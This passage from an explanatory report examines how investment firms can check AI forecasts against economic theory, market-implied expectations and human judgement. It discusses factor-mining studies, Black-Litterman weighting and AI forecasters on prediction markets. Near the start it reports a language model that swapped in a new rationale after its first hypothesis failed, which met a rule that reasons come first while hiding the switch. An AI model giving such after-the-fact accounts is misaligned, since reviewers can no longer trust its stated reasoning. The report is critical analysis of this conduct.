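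It is also easy to satisfy the letter of the rule that reasons come first. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Do Financial Research?*, gave a language model 66 accounting variables and 24 mathematical operations with which to build signals. Before each test, the model had to state an economic mechanism and the direction of the effect. After each round it received the results and revised its proposals. Over seven rounds it proposed 280 signals:

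| Stage | Signals left |
|---|---|
| Proposed | 280 |
| Significant in the predicted direction | 159 |
| Informative independently of the other signals | 38 |
| Survived the strictest tests | about 6–9 |

The strictest tests included corrections for the number of attempts and comparisons with 209 published signals.

The share of proposals that were significant rose from 44% in the first round to 78% in the sixth. This rise may not reflect learning, because every round used the same history of returns, from 1963 to 2024. Liu and colleagues warn that this made the search in-sample. In one case the model proposed that companies with more profit per dollar of research spending would earn higher returns. The result had the wrong sign, so the model switched to a rationale based on how much companies spend on research. It proposed the new rationale before that rationale was tested but after the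 old one had failed, so a reviewer who saw only the final hypothesis and its date would find nothing wrong.

### Published theories against a computer search

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) tested whether academic theory improves on a blind search in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* They have revised the paper several times, including in December 2025. Peer review ought to favour theory, since it takes about five years on average and involves professors at leading universities.

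For the blind search, Chen and colleagues took 242 variables, nearly all from company accounts. They divided one variable by another, or divided the yearly change in one by the previous year's value of another, which gave about 29,000 ratios. Then they matched each of about 200 published predictors with ratios that had a t-statistic above 2 over the years the original researchers had studied. They rescaled every strategy to earn 1% a month in those years and compared their later returns.

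Published and mined predictors both kept about half of their original return. The quantitative trader Samir Varma summarises the December 2025 figures in *The Emperor Has No Alpha*. Published predictors kept 56%, and mined ones 50% or 51%. After adjustment for market risk, the figures were 60% and 52%. After further adjustment for company size, value and momentum, the mined strategies did better. None of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero.

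Even the most famous findings had no consistent advantage over mined alternatives. Buying stocks that are cheap relative to book value earned 0.61% a month after the original study, against 0.65% for the mined alternatives. Buying small companies earned 0.15%, against 0.42%. Only momentum beat its mined alternatives, by 0.72% to 0.52%, so the three results together are not evidence for theory.

The type of theory made little difference either, though the results have changed between versions. In a July 2023 version, returns that researchers had attributed to risk fell by 65% after publication, compared with 50% for the rest. The June 2024 abstract still reported that predictors with risk-based explanations or formal economic models did worse than others. In the December 2025 conclusion, reprinted by the blogger himaginary (2026), Chen and colleagues find risk-based research about as good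 as data mining. Varma thinks the new figures still show risk-based predictors trailing on most measures. It is safer to conclude that theory made no reliable difference in either direction.

Predictors from papers that offered no theory did best, keeping between 9 and 31 percentage points more of their return, depending on the measure. Chen and colleagues describe this as some sign of modest outperformance.

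The computer search also turned up many of the academics' ideas. In the June 2024 version, Chen and colleagues searched only data from 1963 to 1980. The strongest ratios involved investment, share and debt issuance, inventory growth, and accruals (the gap between reported profit and cash received). Academics published most of these ideas as predictors years or decades later. Some academics may have found the pattern first and the theory afterwards, in which case the study partly compares two kinds of data mining.

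### What the comparison leaves open

Accountants designed the variables in the blind search to measure profit, debt and investment, so economic judgement had already shaped its inputs, which would not be true of a search through ticker symbols. Chen and colleagues' result is therefore little evidence on whether a firm should use theory to choose a model's inputs, which is one of the uses Arnott and colleagues recommend. The result does weaken their case against the strategy based on rental commitments, because that strategy is an odd-looking ratio of accounting variables, and such ratios kept about half of their return.

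The study also did not test the full check. Researchers can satisfy a journal's referees with a theory they devised after seeing the result, and they may never have tested its other implications. Nobody sorted the 200 predictors by whether the researchers had committed to a prediction in advance. The papers behind these predictors appeared between 1973 and 2016, and Chen and colleagues caution that research practices change. They also tested one predictor at a time, whereas a machine-learning model may combine hundreds.

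Larry Swedroe, who writes about investment research for Alpha Architect, argued in reply to the 2023 version that an explanation is necessary but not sufficient. Swedroe wants a return to be statistically significant, persist over time, appear in many markets, survive changes in definition and trading costs, and have an explanation based on risk or behaviour. This is a reasonable defence of using theory alongside other tests. But predictors without an explanation did slightly better than those with one, when they should have done worse if an explanation were necessary.

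The usefulness of theory also depends on why returns fade. McLean and Pontiff examined 97 published predictors and found that returns were 26% lower after the original sample ended and 58% lower after publication (summarised by the CFA Institute, 2016). They attributed the 32-point difference to investors trading on the research. Linnainmaa tested modern trading rules on financial data going back to 1918 and estimated that about half of the published rules were false, which points to a larger role for luck.

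A better theory check might have screened out the lucky rules, but it could not have stopped other investors from copying the real ones. A convincing published explanation may even lead investors to copy a rule sooner. Varma quotes Peter Brown of the hedge fund manager Renaissance Technologies, who argued that strong signals which made obvious sense would have disappeared long ago. On that view, an investor who insists on a good explanation will tend to choose the signals with the most competition.

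### Theory inside the model

A firm can also build theory into a model, so that some bad forecasts never reach a reviewer. Campbell and Thompson did this in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (2008). Goyal and Welch had found that popular predictors of the stock market, such as the dividend yield, mostly failed to beat the historical average out of sample. Campbell and Thompson added two restrictions. If a predictor's estimated effect had the opposite sign from the one theory implied, they set it to zero. If the model forecast that stocks would return less than the risk-free rate, they set the forecast excess return to zero, reasoning that investors would not hold risky stocks for less than they could earn safely.

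These limits improved the forecasts, and many predictors then beat the historical average by a small margin. Campbell and Thompson also showed why even this can be valuable. For an investor who balances return against variance, using the forecast raises the average return by a proportion of roughly R²/S², where S is the market's Sharpe ratio over the same interval. If the monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.11, S² is about 0.012, so an R² of only 0.005 would raise the average return by about 40%. Part of the increase comes from taking more risk.

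Sign restrictions from theory work because a few years of noisy returns can easily produce an estimate with the wrong sign. They can also introduce hindsight, since economists who decide today what sign theory implies know how the past turned out. As a precaution, *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* takes even the direction of its trades from past data rather than from theory.

Luyang Chen, Pelger and Zhu went further in *Deep Learning in Asset Pricing* (2024), and trained a neural network to satisfy a central condition of asset-pricing theory. If markets offer no free profits, there is a discount factor M, high in bad times and low in good ones, such that every asset's return above the risk-free rate, R^e, satisfies:

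E[M R^e] = 0

An asset that does well when M is high works like insurance, so investors accept a lower average return on it. One network produces a formula for M. A second finds the portfolios that violate the condition most, and the first then revises its formula to price them correctly. Out of sample, the resulting portfolio had an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.6, against 1.5 for a neural network trained only to forecast returns. This is better evidence for theory than the journal comparison, because here theory changed what the model learned.

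Those figures, however, exclude trading costs. In *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* (2023), Avramov, Cheng and Metzker examined several machine-learning strategies, including the one built on the no-arbitrage condition. They found that much of the profit came from stocks that are hard to trade. It shrank considerably when they excluded the smallest companies or companies in financial distress, and it was also much lower outside periods of high market volatility. Trading costs reduced it further, because the strategies turned over their holdings quickly and took extreme positions. The models still found mispriced stocks, and their purchases remained profitable in recent years.

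Other research also suggests that results weaken when small companies count for less. Chen and colleagues found that the mined strategies with the most negative returns kept 83% of their return in the following year when every stock had equal weight, but only 43% when large companies counted for more. Liu and colleagues report that Hou, Xue and Zhang repeated 452 published findings with less weight on tiny companies, and 65% of them failed.

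Asking about limits to arbitrage may therefore be the most useful part of the theory check. Reviewers don't have to decide which theory of markets is right. If a model's profits depend on investors mispricing tiny companies, a reviewer at a large fund can ask for the backtest to be rerun without those companies and see how much profit remains.

### Models too large for a story

Some models are too large for anyone to give a reason for each part. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou defended such models in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), proving, under stated assumptions, that models with more parameters than observations can forecast returns better than simple ones. Models this large risk memorising noise, which their method limits by shrinking the coefficients towards zero so that no single one matters much.

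In their main example, a model forecast the US stock market's monthly return from 15 standard economic and financial variables. They turned these into as many as 12,000 random nonlinear combinations and trained the model on only 12 months of data at a time. The forecasts still produced a profitable strategy for moving in and out of the market. No reviewer could give an economic reason for 12,000 coefficients that the model re-estimates every month.

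Nagel showed in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025) that the strategy is simpler than it looks. With so many parameters and so few observations, the forecast reduces to a weighted average of the 12 returns in the training data:

forecast = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂

The model gives the most weight to months when the 15 variables were most similar to their current values. Those variables change slowly, so the most similar months are usually the most recent. The model therefore buys after the market has risen, which is a momentum strategy, and takes smaller positions when conditions are volatile. Momentum of this kind happened to do well in the historical data.

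Nagel then reasoned, much as a theory check requires, that if the model really learned from its data, it should learn to bet on reversals when returns tend to reverse. Nagel created artificial data with that property, but the model followed the same momentum strategy and performed badly.

Kelly and Malamud replied in *Understanding the Virtue of Complexity* (2025) that the case for large models rests on general theory and on evidence beyond this one example. Both sides may be right, because the mathematical result can hold even if the 12-month example demonstrates it poorly. Nagel's analysis is more useful to an investment firm because it revealed a recognisable strategy inside a model that seemed impossible to interpret, and a condition under which that strategy would lose money.

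Large models have nevertheless gained ground in practice. AQR Capital Management, a US fund manager that uses quantitative models, had long insisted on an economic rationale for its signals, but press reports in 2025 described it as more willing to rely on machine learning and to accept signals without a full economic explanation. Kelly, who led machine-learning research at AQR, had co-written the 2020 warning that scarce return data limit what machines can learn about finance. The reported change shows that an experienced firm finds the argument for unexplained signals convincing, but not that such signals make money, and AQR has a commercial interest in the method.

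Even a real signal is harder to monitor if the firm can't explain it. A firm that knows why a return exists can look for signs that the reason no longer holds, such as a fall in the cost of short selling or the arrival of many new competitors. Without an explanation, it has to judge the signal mainly by its noisy returns.

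## What can market expectations reveal about a model's forecast?

A market price gives a reviewer a second forecast to compare with the model's. The gap between them shows how wrong other investors would have to be for the model to be right. In prediction markets, where people bet on events, most AI forecasters tested so far have been less accurate than the price, although averaging a good AI forecast with the price has been more accurate than using either alone. The comparison helps little when the price is badly wrong, or when the people who built the model also decide how much to trust it.

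### A price as a forecast

A typical prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If the contract trades at 36 cents, anyone who thinks the event is more than 36% likely has a reason to buy, and anyone who thinks it is less likely has a reason to sell. The price settles where buying and selling balance, so it is a rough estimate of the event's probability. This estimate is one kind of *market-implied expectation*, the forecast of return, growth or probability that would justify the current market price.

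Market prices react quickly to news. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report from the hedge fund manager Bridgewater, gives the example of a contract on whether Grok 4, an AI model, would come out before the end of 2025. On 27 June Elon Musk announced that it would be released just after 4 July, and the probability implied by the contract's price jumped to between 95% and 99%. A forecaster who read the announcement a day later could have predicted the release correctly and still made almost no money.

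*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that profit generally requires finding events the market has mispriced. A correct bet at 20 cents is better evidence of skill than one at 99 cents, which is almost no evidence. But one in five bets at 20 cents should win by luck even if the market is right, so a model has to win such bets repeatedly to show skill.

If a model values a company's shares at far more than their price, the most likely explanation is that the model is wrong, because many investors have studied the same company and traded its shares at the lower price. A reviewer should want a specific reason to think otherwise. For example, the model may use data that few others have, or limits to arbitrage may have kept the price wrong.

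### Implied growth

The simplest way to extract a forecast from a share price is to assume that the company's cash flow will grow at a constant rate for ever. The share is then worth:

P = C / (r − g)

Here P is the price, C is next year's cash flow per share, r is the annual return investors require and g is the growth rate. Solving for growth gives:

g = r − C / P

Suppose a share's price is 100, next year's cash flow is 4 and investors require a return of 8%. The price implies growth of 8% − 4% = 4% a year. A model that forecasts 6% growth implies a value of 4 / (0.08 − 0.06) = 200. For the model to be right, the share would have to be worth twice what investors are paying for it, even though the growth rates differ by only two percentage points.

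The price shows only the difference between the required return, r, and expected growth, g. A price of 100 would also be right if investors expected 6% growth and required a 10% return. Their growth forecast would then match the model's, but they would see more risk in the company, so a reviewer should check how the model accounts for risk before concluding that the shares are underpriced.

The share's value also depends on how long the growth lasts. If the model forecasts 6% growth for ten years and 4% after that, the share is worth about 115. Most of the apparent mispricing came from assuming that the faster growth would never end.

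### Implied returns

A portfolio manager needs expected returns for many assets at once, and can infer them from how much of each asset investors hold. The usual starting point is an optimiser that balances expected return against variance. If it is free to borrow, the best weights are, as Xing, Du and colleagues set out in *AI reshaping financial modeling* (2025):

w* = (δΣ)⁻¹μ

In this formula, w* is the list of portfolio weights and μ is the list of expected returns above the risk-free rate. Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each asset's return varies and how the returns move together. δ measures risk aversion.

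*Reverse optimisation* runs the calculation backwards. It assumes that the market as a whole already holds the best portfolio, and solves for the returns that would make this true:

π = δΣw_m

Here w_m is each asset's share of total market value, and π is the list of implied returns.

Suppose stocks make up 60% of the market and bonds 40%. Stocks have a volatility of 18% and bonds 6%, the correlation between them is 0.1, and δ is 2.5. The implied return on stocks is 2.5 × (0.18² × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.18 × 0.06 × 0.4), or about 5.0% above the risk-free rate. The same calculation for bonds gives 0.5%. If a model forecasts that stocks will return 11% above the risk-free rate, its forecast is more than twice the return that would justify investors' holdings.

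Doubling δ doubles every implied return, so reverse optimisation is more reliable for comparing assets with each other than for judging whether returns in general will be high or low.

### The Black-Litterman model

An investor who used implied returns alone would hold the market. Black and Litterman (1992), in *Global Portfolio Optimization*, proposed using these returns as a neutral starting point and tilting the portfolio towards the investor's own views. They wanted to fix a practical problem with optimisers, which magnified forecast errors and so tended to produce unreasonable portfolios.

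The Black-Litterman formula for the combined expected returns, μ_BL, is:

μ_BL = π + τΣPᵀ(PτΣPᵀ + Ω)⁻¹(q − Pπ)

The symbols π and Σ have the same meaning as before. The others are:

- q, the list of returns that the investor or model forecasts, known as *views*
- P, a matrix that shows which assets each view concerns (Pᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped)
- Ω, a matrix that holds the uncertainty of the views
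- τ, a small number that scales Σ to give the uncertainty of the market-implied returns

The last bracket, q − Pπ, is the difference between the model's forecast and the market's expectation. The terms in front of it determine how far the investor moves from the market's expectation towards the model's forecast.

With a single asset, the formula reduces to:

combined return = m + [s_m² / (s_m² + s_f²)] × (f − m)

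Here m is the market-implied return, f is the model's forecast, and s_m and s_f are their standard errors, or typical error sizes. If the market-implied return is 5% with a standard error of 2 points, and the model's forecast is 11% with a standard error of 4 points, the fraction is 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2 and the combined return is 5% + 0.2 × 6% = 6.2%. The forecast gets a weight of one fifth because its standard error is twice the market's and the formula squares both.

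The effect on the portfolio is large. Given 11% for stocks and the implied 0.5% for bonds, an optimiser that can borrow would put 135% of the fund's money in stocks. Given 6.2% for stocks instead, it would put in 75%, while the market portfolio holds 60%. *The Intuition Behind Black-Litterman Model Portfolios* describes the result as market weights plus deviations towards the investor's views.

### Who sets the confidence

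The formula takes Ω as given. In the original method the investor supplies it, but at a firm that uses AI the model's developer may supply it. The table repeats the stock example with different claimed standard errors for the forecast.

| Claimed standard error | Weight on the forecast | Combined return | Share in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 80% | 9.8% | 120% |
| 2 points | 50% | 8.0% | 98% |
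| 4 points | 20% | 6.2% | 75% |
| 8 points | 6% | 5.4% | 65% |

A developer who believes in an overfitted model can claim a standard error of 1 point, and the market check then has almost no effect. Raising τ has the same effect because it makes the market-implied return look less certain. *Deconstructing Black-Litterman*, from New Frontier Advisors, argues that the method tends to give personal views too much confidence. The firm promotes a competing method, but the table shows how easily a personal view can be given too much weight.

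Xing and colleagues suggest basing confidence in a signal on its track record, so that a signal that has been right about direction 70% of the time counts for more than one with a 55% record. This is better than asking the developer, provided the record is sound. A backtest inflated by look-ahead bias would make the model seem more precise, as well as more profitable, than it is. It is safer to use live forecasts. It is also safer to have someone independent of the developers set the confidence before anyone sees the proposed trades, because a committee that sets it afterwards can choose whichever number produces the portfolio it already wanted.

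### Views from language models

Several researchers have replaced the investor's views with a language model's. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM-Generated Views into Mean-Variance Optimization Using the Black-Litterman Model*, gave four small models the name, industry and two weeks of daily returns of each of 50 large US companies. They asked each model ten times per stock to predict the average daily return over the next two weeks. They used the average answer as the view and the variance of the answers as its uncertainty in Ω.

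This variance measures how consistent a model is, not how accurate it is. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a variance of zero, so the formula would give its forecast full weight.

Lee and colleagues tested the portfolios from June 2024 to February 2025. The Llama 3.1 portfolio gained 67% at an annual rate and the Qwen 2 portfolio gained 15%, while the GPT-4o-mini and Gemma portfolios lost 13% and 26%. The S&P 500 gained 12%. Holding all 50 stocks in equal amounts had the best Sharpe ratio, 2.51 against 2.18 for the Llama portfolio. Eight months is too short to show which model forecasts best. The researchers also chose the companies by their size in March 2025, after the test had ended, which favoured shares that had risen. But the spread of results shows that starting from market-implied returns did little to restrain the models' forecasts. The Llama portfolio was often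 concentrated in a few stocks because some of the model's forecasts were extreme.

Xing and colleagues describe a more elaborate system by Colasanto and colleagues, which turned Financial Times articles into views and updated the portfolio every hour. It did better than a version that ignored the news. This suggests that the news signal was useful, but it does not show whether the market-implied returns protected the portfolio from bad signals.

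Some Black-Litterman models don't start from market expectations. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) includes a Black-Litterman portfolio that calculates π from equal weights instead of market values. It therefore starts from the returns that would justify holding every stock in equal amounts, rather than the returns implied by market values. A reviewer who sees "Black-Litterman" in a model's documentation should check which weights the developers used.

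### Tests against prediction markets

Prediction markets allow a cleaner test than share prices, because each question has a definite answer within weeks or months. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

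In Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, several copies of a language model search the news and estimate a probability independently. A supervising agent looks for disagreements between them and searches again to settle them. A statistical correction then pushes the result away from 50%, because language models hedge too much. Alur and colleagues compared the system with market prices in three tests:

| Test | Questions | Market price | AIA Forecaster alone | Combined |
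|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily traded markets, April–May 2025 | 1,610 | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 |
| Market questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark | 76 | 0.096 | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| Live markets, August 2025 | 64 | 0.111 | 0.100 | not tested |

On the heavily traded markets, the price was more accurate than the AI, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The best combination gave about two-thirds of the weight to the price and one-third to the AI, and reduced the error by about 4% compared with the price alone. The 95% interval for the AI's weight ran from 12% to 47%, so the AI probably had some information that the price lacked. In the ForecastBench test, the researchers combined the two by putting the price in the AI's prompt. Averaging those forecasts with the price again made them slightly worse (0.079), which could also happen to firms whose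 models already use market prices as an input.

The 1,610 questions are a smaller sample than they appear, because they came from 322 markets, each asked about on five dates, and many share an outcome. The two larger tests were also retrospective, and Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date. In a separate check, however, removing suspect results barely changed the scores. The live test avoided this problem, but its 64 markets were too few to distinguish the AI's accuracy from that of the market price. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, describes Alur and colleagues' report as the most careful so far but calls for more rigorous tests. All the questions had yes-or-no answers, so the results provide little evidence about forecasting returns.

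*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also found that combining market and model forecasts helped. It studied markets on whether executives would use a particular word on an earnings call. Asking the language model to start from the market's probability and evaluate it gave better-calibrated forecasts, particularly where the market was uncertain.

AI forecasters have improved since 2025. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But when Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, compared 527 of the benchmark's forecasters with market prices in *The Copier Line*, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price and none was significantly more accurate, after allowing for the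 number of comparisons. ForecastBench's own baseline models were much more accurate when given the market price, but they would have been more accurate still if they had submitted it unchanged.

Results with real money vary widely. Zhang and colleagues gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on the prediction market Kalshi for 57 days in early 2026, and the models lost between 16% and 31%. They lost 1.1% on average on Polymarket, where they could search for markets themselves and traded for about half as long. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported in September 2026 that the forecasting company FutureSearch had gained 6% on $100,000 since June by betting where its AI disagreed with Kalshi's prices. A developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's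 history and so a poor guide to what a typical system earns. Some AI systems may now be able to beat these markets, but a firm would need a long record of live trading to know whether its own system could.

### People who forecast with AI

A reviewer who sees an AI forecast may not use it well. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a pilot study with 30 Polymarket questions on economics, business and international relations. The analysis covered 77 people in teams of three, 42 of whom had access to a language model. Each person entered their own forecasts. Ming grouped the 42 by how they had used the AI. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100.

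| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | – | 3.5 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Deferred to the AI | 24 | 10.4 |
| Had no AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Used the AI to confirm a guess | 9 | 31.7 |

Most people either deferred to the AI or used it to confirm what they already thought. Those who deferred did worse than the weakest of the four models did on its own, which was a score of 7.1, so they can't have copied the AI's answers faithfully. Those who sought confirmation did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time, which scores 25.

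The nine who reasoned with the AI did slightly worse than the market on average, although Ming concludes that they matched or exceeded it, and some individuals did. Anyone who had submitted the market price would have beaten every group's average.

The ability to see things from another person's perspective modestly predicted who forecast well with AI (r = −0.32 with the error score, p = 0.04), but general cognitive ability did not (r = −0.10). Ming presents these results as preliminary. The participants answered a flyer in Berkeley, California, and were not professional investors. They were not assigned a way of using the AI, so the differences in accuracy may come from differences between the people rather than from the method. Teammates also worked together, and nine people could come from as few as three teams. The study also did not control when people made their forecasts relative to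 the market price, so some may have had newer information than the price they were compared with.

### When the price is wrong

In a bubble, pulling a model's forecast towards the price can make a good forecast worse. Investors can use the implied-growth calculation to spot a possible bubble. If the share in the earlier example rose to 400 with the same cash flow and required return, its price would imply 7% growth for ever. If the economy grew at 4%, the company would eventually have to be bigger than the economy.

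Reverse optimisation does not show whether an asset is overpriced. If stocks doubled in price while bonds stayed the same, stocks would rise from 60% to 75% of the market. With the same δ and Σ, their implied return would rise from 5.0% to 6.1%, although investors would be paying twice as much for the same cash flows. A firm that worries about bubbles should therefore check valuations separately, though this will not show when an overpriced asset will fall.

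Markets can also overreact for short periods. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders increasingly bet that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has reason to choose flattering examples. However, its *Alternative data* cites a Financial Times analysis that found superforecasters 30% more accurate than futures on Federal Reserve decisions in 2024 and 2025. The sample is small because the Federal Reserve normally makes only eight scheduled decisions a year.

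*Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports on a study that seems to contradict this. Both findings can be true, because a market that puts a 92% probability on the right outcome has picked correctly but is less accurate than a forecaster who said 100%.

Thin markets are a weaker check because fewer people have staked money on the price. In their largest test, Alur and colleagues included only markets with at least 5,000 contracts traded, and the market price was more accurate than their AI. On the ForecastBench questions, which had no such minimum, the AI was more accurate, though the questions also differed in other ways. The stock market equivalent is a tiny company that few analysts follow, although trading costs may use up the profit from a wrong price.

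### When models and prices move together

Agreement between a model's forecast and the market's is reassuring only if the two are independent, which is becoming harder to assume. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic says customers already use its system when making trading decisions, and a co-founder of Preseen expects AI to dominate prediction markets soon. If funds with similar models have already bought a stock, its price partly reflects their forecasts, so a reviewer who treats the price as support for the model may be counting the same forecast twice.

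The simple version of Black-Litterman assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the market's. In the example with standard errors of 2 and 4 points, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors would cut the best weight on the forecast from 20% to zero. The model would add no information beyond the price, even though it would still look like a separate source.

Relying on the price also reduces profit when the model is right. In the same example, the model's forecast alone would have raised the share in stocks 75 percentage points above the market's 60%, but the combined forecast raised it by 15. The fund gives up four-fifths of the extra holding in stocks, and four-fifths of the extra profit if stocks do return 11%. If it adjusts every forecast to match the consensus, it holds the market portfolio, which an index fund offers for much lower fees.

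An AI system can lose its edge in this way before a reviewer sees the forecast. The Financial Times tested one on Federal Reserve decisions from November 2024 onwards and found that it only matched the market. According to Good Judgment, the system's explanation for its April 2026 forecast stated that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

A firm can keep more of its edge by using the gap to decide which forecasts to investigate than by averaging every forecast with the price. For the company whose price implied 4% growth, an analyst would look for what led the model to forecast 6%. If it was a contract the company had announced a month earlier, other investors would almost certainly have known about it too.

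## When is an investor's intuition worth trusting?

A reviewer who has compared a forecast with theory and market prices may still feel, from experience, that the forecast is wrong. That feeling is most reliable in work that offers dependable clues and quick, clear feedback, and picking stocks offers little of either. Professional investors have some skill, but the best evidence of it comes from decisions they research at length, and their quicker decisions tend to cost money.

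### Intuition as recognition

Psychologists explain intuition as recognition. Something in a situation matches a pattern in a person's memory, and an answer comes to mind from memory before they have reasoned it out. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) takes this definition from the economist Herbert Simon. Daniel Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition.

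For intuition to be trustworthy, the environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. A burning building, for example, usually shows some warning signs before it collapses. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with fast, unambiguous feedback. The outcome need not be certain. Poker players can develop real skill because good bets pay off more often than bad ones, even though any single hand may lose. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise of this kind exists but develops only under particular conditions.

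People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so infected them and made the hunches come true. Something similar can happen when a large fund buys a thinly traded stock over several weeks. Its own orders push the price up, and the manager may take the rise as proof of good judgement.

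### Market making, stock picking and asset allocation

Some investment jobs provide far more feedback than others. If someone's judgements are right 53% of the time, it takes about 1,100 independent results to distinguish them from coin-flipping by the usual standard of two standard errors.

| Work | Assumed pace | Time to 1,100 results |
|---|---|---|
| Market making | 200 trades a day | about a week |
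| Stock picking | 50 decisions a year | 22 years |
| Long-horizon allocation | 1 decision a year | over 1,000 years |

These times are too short in practice, particularly for market makers, because trades made on the same day are related.

Market makers quote prices at which they will buy and sell. They earn the difference, and lose money when the other side knows something they do not. A burst of buying from a usually well-informed client is a plausible cue that the price will rise, and the market maker can see within minutes whether it does. Market making could therefore meet both conditions for trustworthy intuition, which are reliable cues and prompt feedback. A machine may still do the job better, since Kahneman and Klein also expect algorithms to outperform people in highly predictable settings, where people make mistakes when their attention lapses.

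The closest evidence comes from futures traders who held positions for between a few seconds and a few hours. In *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor*, Kandasamy, Garfinkel and colleagues (2016) asked 18 male traders at one hedge fund to count their own heartbeats without touching their pulse. The traders were more accurate than 48 men who did not trade, and the more accurate traders had made more money and lasted longer in the business. Their confidence in their counts was unrelated to accuracy or profit. A second heartbeat test did not predict profit or how long traders lasted, and the study could not establish cause. *How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in Financial Decision-Making* treats the finding as credible because it fits earler brain research, but concedes that the result alone could have been a fluke.

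Stock pickers get less feedback and weaker cues. Kahneman and Klein consider the future value of a single stock nearly unpredictable, because the price would already reflect any public information that predicted it. They add that professionals can be expert at some parts of their work and not others. An analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced, which also depends on what other investors expect. A reviewer's intuition that a model's sales forecast for a retailer is too high therefore deserves more weight than an intuition that the retailer's shares will fall.

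The conditions for developing reliable intuition are worst in long-horizon allocation, such as deciding how much of a pension fund to hold in stocks over the next decade. The result arrives years later and is also affected by wars, elections and changes in interest rates. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, in which experts made long-range predictions no better than untrained newspaper readers did. An investment chief who bought heavily in 2009 may become confident because of that one excellent result, but it is far too little evidence to show skill.

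### The broken leg

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the professionals had. A later review of 136 studies, which Kahneman and Klein summarise, found that the formulas did better in 63, the professionals did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Much of the formulas' advantage came from their consistency, since people often judge the same case differently on different days.

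Meehl described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. Suppose the formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the prediction, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs, which are too rare to have mattered in the data.

A cash takeover is a good equivalent in investing. Suppose a company's shares trade at 38 until a buyer agrees to pay 50 per share in cash, and the price jumps to 49. A model that ranks stocks by recent returns now records a 29% gain and recommends buying. But the most a new buyer can expect to make is 1 per share, unless a higher bid appears, and the price could fall back to 38 if the deal collapses. To catch this, the reviewer needs information the model lacks, but only public news that the price already reflects. A model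 that also uses news as an input might catch it without a reviewer.

People see broken-leg exceptions far more often than they occur. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in a 1989 review that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula made more wrong corrections than right ones. One reason is that every case has details that make it feel exceptional. A company may have a new chief executive, a lawsuit and a rumoured product delay, all of which are common among the companies in the model's data. Confidence does little to separate these details from a real exception, because it depends more on how well the details fit together than on how much they predict. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, and he still felt sure after statistics showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

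Even reviewers who are quite good at spotting exceptions would make many mistakes when overriding the model, simply because exceptions are rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 recommendations should be overridden because the model missed a decisive fact. A reviewer who catches 18 of these, but also wrongly overrides 10% of the other 980, will override 116 recommendations in total and be right in 18 cases, or about 16%.

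Those overrides could still be profitable. If each correct one avoids a loss of 10% on the position, and each mistaken one gives up an expected gain of 0.5%, the reviewer avoids 180 points of losses and gives up 49 points of gains. If the reviewer wrongly saw a broken leg in 40% of ordinary cases instead, the gains given up would rise to 196 points and the overrides would lose money. So a low success rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer is doing harm, but frequent overrides should cause concern.

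### Careful buying and careless selling

The best evidence on professional stock pickers comes from *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021; published in *The Journal of Finance* in 2023). The paper examines 4.4 million trades in 783 portfolios between 2000 and 2016. The portfolios averaged $573 million, and most belonged to pension funds and other large institutions. In all but 22, managers chose stocks by studying accounts, talking to company executives and using their own judgement.

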